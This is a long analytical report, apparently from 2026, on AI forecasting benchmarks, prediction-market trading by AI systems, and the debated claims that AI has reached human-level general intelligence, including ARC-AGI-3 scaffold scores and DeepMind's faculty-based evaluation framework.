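| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Market price shown to forecasters | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own simple models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |

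A program that only copied the price would finish less than five points behind the superforecasters. The simple models did worse than such a program even when given the price, so their changes to the price made it less accurate on average. Without the price, they were barely better than answering 50% every time. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

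Dominus then tested which of 527 forecasters had beaten the market. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. Without the correction, two appeared to beat it, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, but that is about as many as luck alone should produce. A forecaster exactly as good as the market has a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat it, and by Dominus's count about 90 forecasters might be that good.

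Dominus thinks these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison group from the start, but less so for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out for leading the same leaderboard. With the correction, the superforecasters haven't demonstrably beaten the market either, so the result doesn't show that people are better than AI.

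The test is also harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus says the 442 did worse than the price they had been given, but the test compares them with the price on the due date, ten days later. On 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A forecaster who copied the older price would score 0.0076 worse than the newer price on average, so some forecasters who failed the test may have improved on the price they saw. On the leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above the baseline of copying the older price.

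Forecasts close to the market price don't prove that a system copied it. One anonymous system, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But about half of all market questions have a price below 5% or above 95%, where any two sensible forecasters are likely to give similar answers.

The institute itself reported GPT-4.5's copying in October 2025. It told Dominus that it uses the newer price because tournament systems have tools to look for up-to-date information. A system therefore can't outscore the market by copying an old price, but it could still outscore most systems on the leaderboard. Dominus recommends marking the copying score on the chart so that readers can see this.

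*AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows why it matters whether an AI system is compared with a market or a group of people. It claimed parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench eight months before the institute did, but its system trailed the market on a harder set of questions.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values instead of yes or no. It doesn't appear to have published results from the new round yet. That round would replace the old baseline, but it wouldn't address the complaint about teamwork unless the superforecasters also got more time together and could update their forecasts.

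### Conditional and causal forecasts

A government considering a policy needs to know what would happen with it and without it. In answering a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another occurs. Prediction markets seldom offer such questions, partly because the markets have to refund every bet if the condition isn't met.

In a related task in ForecastBench's first round, models gave the probability that two events would both happen. GPT-4o was the best model, with a Brier score of 0.130. Karger and colleagues estimated that the superforecasters would have scored 0.076, even if they had treated the two events as unrelated. Models have improved much since then, but they were still weak at conditional questions in the institute's test around late 2025. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump, and that a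 new benchmark was a few months away.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show whether one event causes another. Suppose that in an election year the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 40% chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, the next year has a 60% chance of being bad after a weak economy and a 10% chance after a strong one. The chance of a bad year is then 43% if the opposition wins and 22.5% if it loses, although the election result has no effect on the economy.

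One solution is to ask for separate forecasts for a weak and a strong economy. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people to forecast but feasible for an AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

Forecasting is hard to study because history happens only once. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which a researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns, such as how many cities a civilisation would have at turn 240. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, but the average Brier scores of nine selected models ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, and some were worse than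 the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering 50%.

In a causal test, Lee and colleagues changed a Freeciv civilisation's government to a republic and asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the results. Its Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360. It scored 0.165 in a control condition that changed nothing, so the wording of the question doesn't explain the worse score. The test was a demonstration with few interventions and no human comparison group. In a separate pilot, ten people answered some ordinary Freeciv questions and did about as well as they would have by giving every outcome equal probability.

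Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same Freeciv position many times and comparing a forecast of 70% with how often the event happens, rather than with a single outcome. They could also compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts in the same set of games. If a model failed at causal questions in Freeciv, its users would have reason to be cautious, but success wouldn't prove much about real policy, because the game's computer opponents follow fixed rules.

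### Long-range forecasts and AI's own progress

ForecastBench asks about events up to ten years ahead, so the last answers from its first round won't arrive until 2034. Two years after that round, 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had been resolved. The scores so far therefore favour forecasters who are good at short-range questions.

In Freeciv, the models' error on numerical questions was 4.8 times as large when forecasting 210 turns ahead as when forecasting 30 turns ahead. The models also underestimated how badly things could go. Lee and colleagues cite a related analysis in which, in about half of the longest-range cases, civilisations' treasuries ended up below a level that the model had given them a 10% chance of ending up below.

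Astral Codex Ten mentions a study of people's forecasts over 25 years, but there is no equivalent for AI. The ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of recent events from a model and ask it to predict them. That would be difficult, because a single overlooked article could reveal the answer.

Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. ForecastBench itself is another example. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human baseline by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Cassi's system passed the baseline on market questions in June, though it had not clearly beaten it overall.

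Experts disagree about what these misses mean. They might amount to little more than one piece of bad luck if all five events depended on how fast AI improved. If the events were unrelated and each had a 5% chance, all five would happen only about once in 3.2 million cases. The other explanation is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which may be the wrong method for a field that keeps speeding up.

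Telling an AI to assume rapid progress doesn't solve the problem. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that the AI then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply. A user could instead ask whether a policy would help if superhuman AI arrived by 2030, but nobody has yet shown that AI answers such conditional questions as well as the best people do.

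## Earning money from predictions: Kalshi accounts and trading contests

A forecaster who is more accurate than a betting market can make money by trading on it, so this trading tests both the ability to predict events and the ability to earn money. The most striking result so far is from Kalshi, an American prediction market, where Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting startup Preseen, reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

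People on Kalshi trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 40 cents and the event has a 50% chance of happening, the buyer gains 10 cents on average. The trader on the other side loses the same amount, so traders as a group can't profit, and fees leave them with a loss.

### From $35 to $1.94 million

The claim seems to come from Summer himself. A July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten said that a startup founder had told the blogger his AI had turned $35 into $2 million, and that the blogger believed him. Later that month, the investor Aditya Agarwal (2026) named Summer in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* and said he had made roughly $1.9 million before Preseen was a company. Agarwal's firm led Preseen's first funding round, so he has an interest in people believing the story. In September, the Hindustan Times gave the figure as $1.94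 million and called it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, without naming a source. None of the three accounts mentions an audit or a list of the trades.

It is also unclear how much of the work the AI did. Astral Codex Ten credits the AI, Agarwal credits Summer, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that Summer "used AI tools". If the AI supplied the probabilities while Summer chose the markets and decided how much to bet, both contributed to the profit.

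The account grew by a factor of about 55,000 in seven months, doubling roughly every two weeks. Seven more months at that rate would turn $1.94 million into about $107 billion, more than twice the value of Kalshi, which Fortune called a $40 billion company in November. When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder whether he could repeat his success, he said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar AIs were also starting to compete with him.

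### FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio

A rival startup, FutureSearch, reports a smaller gain. Its Kalshi portfolio, which started at $100,000, had grown by 6% since June, according to the Hindustan Times. The newspaper treats this as real money but doesn't say who checked it. FutureSearch had set up a similar $100,000 portfolio in February, for which it wrote in *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) that "No real trades are placed." The June portfolio may be a new one with real money, or the $6,000 gain may be simulated.

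According to FutureSearch, AI did nearly all the forecasting in the February version. The system ranked about 3,500 open events on Kalshi by trading volume. AI filters removed questions whose answers insiders might know, as well as questions about sports and cryptocurrency, where specialists have an advantage. Six agents researched each remaining question, including one that argued for yes and one that argued for no. Gemini then gave one probability and Claude Opus gave two, and the system used the median of the three. All this cost about 60 cents per question. People designed the procedure and set the rules for buying, such as a minimum gap of 2% between the forecast and the price.

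Although the trades were simulated, the system could buy only what real traders were offering on Kalshi at that moment. It chose 24 bets and tried to put $4,167 into each. Only eight had enough contracts on offer, so it could spend only about half of the $100,000.

The AI's largest disagreement with the market was over whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches in February. The market price implied a 6% chance and the AI estimated 45%, but only $60 worth of contracts were on offer. At 6 cents each, that is 1,000 contracts, with an expected profit of $390 if the AI's estimate was right. When so few contracts are available, a small account can grow at a rate that a large one cannot. Somebody with $35 could have expected to make about $230 on this bet, more than six times the stake, while even the full $390 would be a gain of 0.02% for somebody with $1.94 million.

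The AI may well have been wrong about SpaceX, too. It made the forecast on 26 February, when the month had two days left and other traders could count the launches so far. A big gap between a forecast and the market price can mean the forecaster has missed something.

A 6% gain in about three months would also be weak evidence of skill. Suppose a portfolio spreads $50,000 evenly over 24 independent bets at even odds and keeps another $50,000 in cash. By chance alone, it would gain 6% or more about 27% of the time. But FutureSearch's February bets weren't independent. Four of them favoured the same candidate in a Texas Senate primary, and two were that Ali Khamenei would remain Iran's supreme leader. These six bets made up almost half of the money spent.

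Astral Codex Ten reports that FutureSearch also claims to be beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. The blog's author believes this claim too, but acknowledges that the result could be luck.

### How luck can look like skill

Luck alone could produce an account like Summer's if enough people tried. Suppose a million people each start with $35 and repeatedly bet everything they have on 50-cent contracts that pay $1 half the time. After 16 rounds, which take seven months at one bet every 13 days, about 15 people have $2.3 million each and everyone else has nothing. Someone who looked only at those 15 accounts could mistake luck for forecasting skill.

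Summer's result is more convincing than theirs because few people gamble like this and mispriced contracts can rarely absorb a large bet. So he probably had to win in many markets to turn $100,000 into $1.94 million. His later success in Metaculus tournaments also suggests skill. But popular markets can absorb large bets, so without a list of his trades, we can't rule out that a few trades made most of the money.

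The stories that reach the public are mostly about winners. Kalshi promotes its winning traders in articles such as *These two college students 100xed their initial investment*, in which one of the students recalls losing about $1,000 on weather contracts when he first tried. *Why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets*, a *Wall Street Journal* article in The Currency, describes a former line cook who at first turned about $2,000 into $41,000, partly with a sports betting strategy he developed with AI. The *Journal* reviewed his account records, so his gains are better documented than Summer's, but they don't show that the strategy was good.

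To separate skill from luck, a company would have to disclose all its accounts before trading, so it couldn't later leave out the ones that lost money. It would also need many independent bets. If a bot pays 50 cents for contracts that win 55% of the time, it needs about 380 bets before its expected profit exceeds the usual 95% margin of error. If fees take 2 cents per contract, it needs more than 1,000.

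A trading record should include profit after fees, because the share of winning bets can be misleading. Built This Week's *Can AI actually beat prediction markets* (2026) describes a trading bot that won 66% of its bets but lost money after fees and other market effects. If a trader pays 70 cents for contracts that pay $1 and win 66% of the time, they lose an average of 4 cents per contract even before fees.

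### Contests with real money

Contests between models are better evidence than individual success stories, because every model starts with the same amount and the organisers also report the losers. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, a contest the research company Nof1 ran to find out whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, until 3 November 2025.

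According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, two of the six models made money, with Qwen3 Max finishing with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four ended with between $4,126 (GPT-5) and $5,799 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Together the six lost almost 30% of their money, and an entrant that made no trades would have come third. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok bet on falling prices more than the others did. Those three finished at the bottom, so the ranking may partly reflect which way prices moved in those two weeks.

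Nof1 put $320,000 into the next season and added US stocks, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. Grok 4.20, then an unreleased xAI model, won. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that it gained 12% on average over two weeks and made money in all four of the season's competitions. Four profitable results are better evidence of skill than one, but if the competitions ran at the same time, one lucky guess about the market could have helped in all of them.

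A pre-release version of Grok 4.20 then lost 20% in a longer contest. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All the models had the same instructions, web search and notes. They could trade every 15 to 45 minutes and put up to 15% of their account into any one market. All six lost money. The middle column below is calculated from the other two.

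| Model | Return to 14 February | 15 February to 9 March | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% |

Each model had only one Kalshi account, so the contest can't show how much results would vary between accounts run by the same model. However, the ranking changed between the two periods. The two models that lost most in the first period lost least in the second, while the early leader, Grok 4.20, had the second-largest loss. Some models may have lost less later because they traded less, but these results are hard to explain if the ranking reflects stable differences in skill.

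Grok 4.20's account also shows how much a contest's result depends on when it ends. On 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions, the account was up 15.5%. Five days later, several related bets lost at once, and it fell 9% in a single session. If Zhang and colleagues had ended the contest on 6 February, they would have reported a higher return than the 12% Grok 4.20 made when it won its season of Alpha Arena.

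Zhang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of a model's first predictions mattered most. But GLM-4.7, which lost the least money, ranked only fourth in the share of bets it won among those it held until the outcome. Trading costs may explain much of the losses. Buyers on prediction markets often pay 2 to 5 cents more per contract than they could get by selling it immediately, or $2 to $5 on 100 contracts. The models sold most of their positions early and lost an average of about $5 per trade.

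The contest was also a narrow test of forecasting, because weather made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled bets. The models were mostly predicting temperatures, and they were betting against traders who may have had specialised forecasts.

The same six models lost only 1.1% on average in four weeks of trading on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they could choose from all the markets on the site. They also traded much less there, so the smaller loss might not mean that they chose well. Grok 4.1 Fast did better than the other five because it made no trades. Newer models traded for three days with simulated money and orders that always went through, and their results were mixed.

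These losses are compatible with Summer's claim because Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the models only basic tools, while Summer and FutureSearch built elaborate scaffolds. A trader who can choose any market can also avoid those where other people know more. The contests show that early 2026 models with a simple scaffold couldn't reliably make money from other traders.

### How AI could earn more without forecasting better

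People have made similar amounts on Kalshi. Liam, a guest on the 50 Cent Dollars podcast episode *World's best election trader W/ Iabvek*, had a profit of $1.4 million on Kalshi's leaderboard, most of it from about 16 months of trading. That is less than $90,000 a month, compared with about $277,000 for Summer. But both men are exceptional winners, so they are a poor basis for judging how AI and human traders differ in general. If the Hindustan Times is right about Summer's rank, five other accounts have had better returns, but the newspaper doesn't report whether their owners used AI.

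AI has a clear advantage in the cost of research. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, its true value is 55 cents, and $60 worth are for sale. The expected profit is $6. A person who needs three hours of research earns $2 an hour, while a bot that makes the same forecast with 60 cents of research keeps $5.40. The bot can also check hundreds of other markets that week, and it may trade on each wrong price before anyone else corrects it.

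Profit is a poor measure of a bot's judgment. A bot doesn't have to forecast better than the best people to be profitable, because its owner can make money from small mistakes that good human forecasters don't have time to look for.

Profits also depend on the competition. If every trader used an equally good bot, prices would be more accurate and none of the bots would have an advantage. Fortune reported in November that institutional trading on Kalshi had grown by 4,124% in six months, though some of that may be firms hedging against losses elsewhere. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate these markets. He has a product to sell, but his prediction fits Summer's account of the rivals he already faced. Preseen is now testing its forecasts with hedge funds, which can bet far more in financial markets than anyone can on Kalshi.

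## Claims in 2026 that human level has been reached

Several prominent people said in 2026 that AI had already reached human level. Four academics based this claim on the general ability of language models. OpenAI's president made it when his company released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was referring to an AI that could start a billion-dollar company. They meant different things by human level, so one could be right even if the others are wrong.

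### The comment in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), all academics from the University of California San Diego, made their case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature* on 2 February. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for real competence within each. They don't require a system to be perfect, to master everything or to work like a human brain.

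They sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They think that current models have reached the first two and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

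They compare large language models (LLMs) with a single person. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Johnson. That comparison is fairer than Nilsson's employment test, which no individual could pass. But an ordinary adult can do things that the three levels barely cover, such as learning a job over several months and not repeating last month's mistakes. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper couldn't stick to its own decision to end discount codes. An olympiad medal doesn't make up for forgetting a decision like that, since remembering it is presumably included in "almost all cognitive tasks".

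The philosopher Daniel Story raised a related problem in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics object that some of those tasks require a body, they reply that this objection is biased towards humans. They point out that nobody thought Stephen Hawking less intelligent because he couldn't move. This is a good reason to exclude physical tasks from the definition, but the definition has to state that exclusion.

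### Does it matter how the machine does it?

Most of the published replies object to judging intelligence by behaviour. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, wrote on Daily Nous that a big enough table of prepared answers could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent. When a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answer, and Maudlin thinks this is legitimate evidence that we don't have for a machine. His example shows that behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence. It is less useful for judging real systems, because nobody could build the table, and somebody would have to work out all the answers first.

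Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, argues that the human mind is a black box, unlike a language model. Engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting tokens, so he sees no need to invoke intelligence to explain what they do. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. It seems that no machine could meet this standard, since whatever a machine does results from its mechanism. Token prediction also doesn't explain why a model solves one problem and fails at the next, and Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that researchers don't understand why these systems succeed.

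A third reply has more evidence behind it. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, however, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. This is a better objection than the table of answers because it makes a prediction. A model that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons should fail on unusual cases.

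Their other arguments are weaker. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the standard that current systems fail, but Legg and Hutter's formula measures only the reward an agent collects, not how the agent does it. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years. That is a forecast about the economy, and companies can be slow to adopt a system that can do the work. The freelance projects that agents fail to complete are more direct evidence for their side.

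Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form their own goals or start work unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A system like that may be intelligent, but it can't run a café. They also say that profitability doesn't define intelligence, so even if they are right that models have reached human-level intelligence, it doesn't follow that a model can earn a living.

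*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, argues that the problem is more with the question of whether AI has reached human level than with the answer. It treats human-level intelligence as a mixture of abilities, which AI has in one sense and lacks in another. This seems right, and an example appeared within weeks.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games on a grid. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things and watching what changes, then plan how to win. GPT-5.5, a newer model than any available to Chen and colleagues in February, scored 0.4%.

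The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level of a game, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The score compares the AI's number of actions with this baseline, so an AI that completes a level but takes many more actions scores badly.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person doesn't score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The human baseline also excludes everyone who failed to complete the level, so it is a higher standard than the average person's performance.

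When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of its scores on non-public games. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
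| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

The two scaffolds differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. OpenAI explained in July that the standard one discards the model's private reasoning after every action but keeps its past moves and some brief notes. Once that record exceeds 175,000 characters, the scaffold also drops the oldest part.

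The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and, when the record gets too long, summarises it instead of cutting it off. Neither change gives the model any information about the games. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the Adapter on the games it solved both with and without it, because it didn't have to work out each game again on every turn.

The right score depends on the question. The Adapter seems closer to the conditions the human testers played under, because they could remember their own thoughts. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models from different companies because it is the same for all of them, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

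It is a mistake to compare scores from different scaffolds. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard scaffold. A footnote mentions Astra's different settings. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% with the standard scaffold and Sol's 7.8% ("harness" is another word for scaffold). That is still a very large improvement in about two months.

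TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction, though. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of memory in July, which raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the scaffold were responsible for the 99.9%, Sol should have come much closer. A more elaborate scaffold can apparently make up for a weaker model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the standard scaffold but cleared every level with one that Nvidia built.

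Astra also learned the games faster than people did. With the Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize says it had expected AI to keep needing more trial and error than people, even after it could solve the games. However, Astra was far more expensive than human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than 1,000 human attempts at ARC Prize's rates.

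### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In its announcement, OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement, but doesn't call Astra AGI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further with reporters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him: "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition of AGI, then ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

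ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 test supplied the most striking number, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can learn, as efficiently as a human can. The test covers a small part of that. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same position always has the same result, whereas a shopkeeper's customers can react differently to the same offer. The foundation had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it can't fairly be accused of changing its standard afterwards.

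The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other parts of AGI. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by economically valuable work. The Remote Labor Index fits that definition much better than puzzle games do. In November, Astra failed nearly four-fifths of the index's projects.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the *Rumors* reply, wrote that multiple reports suggested Astra was "a genuine advance", though he wanted to see more, according to a post by gleem in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. He felt vindicated because Astra played each game by turning it into a set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. He objected most sharply to Huang, who declared on X three days after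 the launch that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as replying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly does, since he wrote in his post that Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. People with an incentive are sometimes right, but the missing definition is a bigger problem, because nobody can check the claim without it.

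### Huang's billion-dollar app

Huang said twice in six months that AGI had arrived. In March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he did have a definition to work with. Fridman suggested that AGI would be an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked how far away it was. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell* quotes Huang's answer: "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

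Huang made Fridman's test easier by saying the company needn't last. An AI that built a popular app, made a billion dollars and then went out of business would still count. He compared this to the companies of the dot-com boom, many of which didn't last either.

This removes most of the test's difficulty. Running a company for years requires an agent to deal with staff, competitors and its own past mistakes, while a popular app may need only one good idea and a lot of luck. In the same conversation, Huang said that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia, which suggests he doesn't think they can do his job.

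Huang was also talking about something that could happen, and he didn't name a company that had done it. No AI is known to have passed even Suleyman's test, whose target is a thousand times smaller.

### The $100 billion clause

OpenAI and Microsoft once used a much larger sum to define AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

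The profit threshold came from the investors' contracts, not from a theory of intelligence. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had rights to OpenAI's technology that did not extend to AGI, so OpenAI could have cut off Microsoft's access by declaring that AGI had arrived. A high threshold protected Microsoft against an early declaration.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Apple makes more than $100 billion in profit a year, mostly by selling phones. An AI could also match people at everything and earn its owner very little, if rivals sold equally good systems and drove the price down to the cost of electricity and chips. The reported wording required only that the systems be *capable* of generating the profit, so somebody would have had to judge a profit forecast.

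The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived first. The announcement didn't include the definition the panel would use. OpenAI was still due to stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI, but an amendment in April 2026 removed that condition. The payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of technological progress. On the published terms, Brockman could call Astra AGI without costing Microsoft anything.

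### What the AI companies take in

OpenAI's revenue is growing quickly, but the latest figures aren't official. Axios reported on 29 September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. In mid-August, The Business Times had put the annual rate at just over $40 billion. A rise of about 70% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Reuters reported on 17 August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Such figures are usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so neither company has necessarily received that much in any year.

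If both figures are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year. People earn very roughly $60 trillion a year from work, since world output is a little under $120 trillion a year and labour gets about half. The companies' revenue is therefore about 0.2% of what people earn from work.

Even that 0.2% depends on human work. Thousands of employees build, sell and maintain the models, and the revenue has to cover the chips and electricity before there is any profit. The customers also do much of the work. When a consultant uses a paid subscription to draft a report, the consultant finds the client, decides what the report should cover, corrects the draft and takes the blame if it's wrong. A company that makes spreadsheet software similarly earns money from accountants, even though its software can't do an accountant's job alone.

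Revenue can also understate what AI does. When GPT-5 produces a usable GDPval document, the AI company takes in less than a dollar for work that would have cost about $360 from a professional. If AI did every paid job in the world at 1% of the human wage, AI companies would take in $600 billion a year, less than five times what OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly take in now.

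## Which tests a claim of human-level general intelligence would need

Tests of earning money, producing work and predicting events each measure some human abilities and miss others. A forecasting bot can treat every question as new, so it never has to remember what it learned last month. A model that writes a GDPval document gets a complete request and submits one result, so it never has to notice a problem that nobody has mentioned. Running a business takes more abilities, but when a shop loses money, the loss doesn't show which ability the manager lacked. A claim that AI matches people across the whole range of mental work would need a list of the abilities in that range and a test of each one.

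### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) lists ten faculties to test, taken from research on human thinking. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

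Generation means producing text, speech, movements or computer commands. Burnell and colleagues separate it from reasoning and planning because a system can choose an action badly but carry it out well. For example, Mona, the AI manager of the Stockholm café, presumably wrote a clear order for the 6,000 napkins, even though ordering them was a bad choice. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score the choice and its execution together. Burnell and colleagues still want developers to run tests like these before they put a system to work, because researchers don't yet know how much a weakness in one faculty matters in a real job.

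The procedure has three stages. In the first, an examiner gives the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system can't have seen the answers, and they should vary in format and difficulty. An independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. In the third, the examiner works out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentages instead of a single score.

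The system should be compared with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This sets a rather low standard for specialised skills. If only 2% of the sample could read Portuguese, a system that translated it worse than all of those readers could still rank at the 98th percentile.

In another way, the standard is high. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores below the median on even one faculty as having significant weaknesses. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it must still be far below half. A system could fail this test and still have a better profile than most of the people in the sample.

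The paper's profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them.

### GPT-5's 57%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores real models on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI.

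| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
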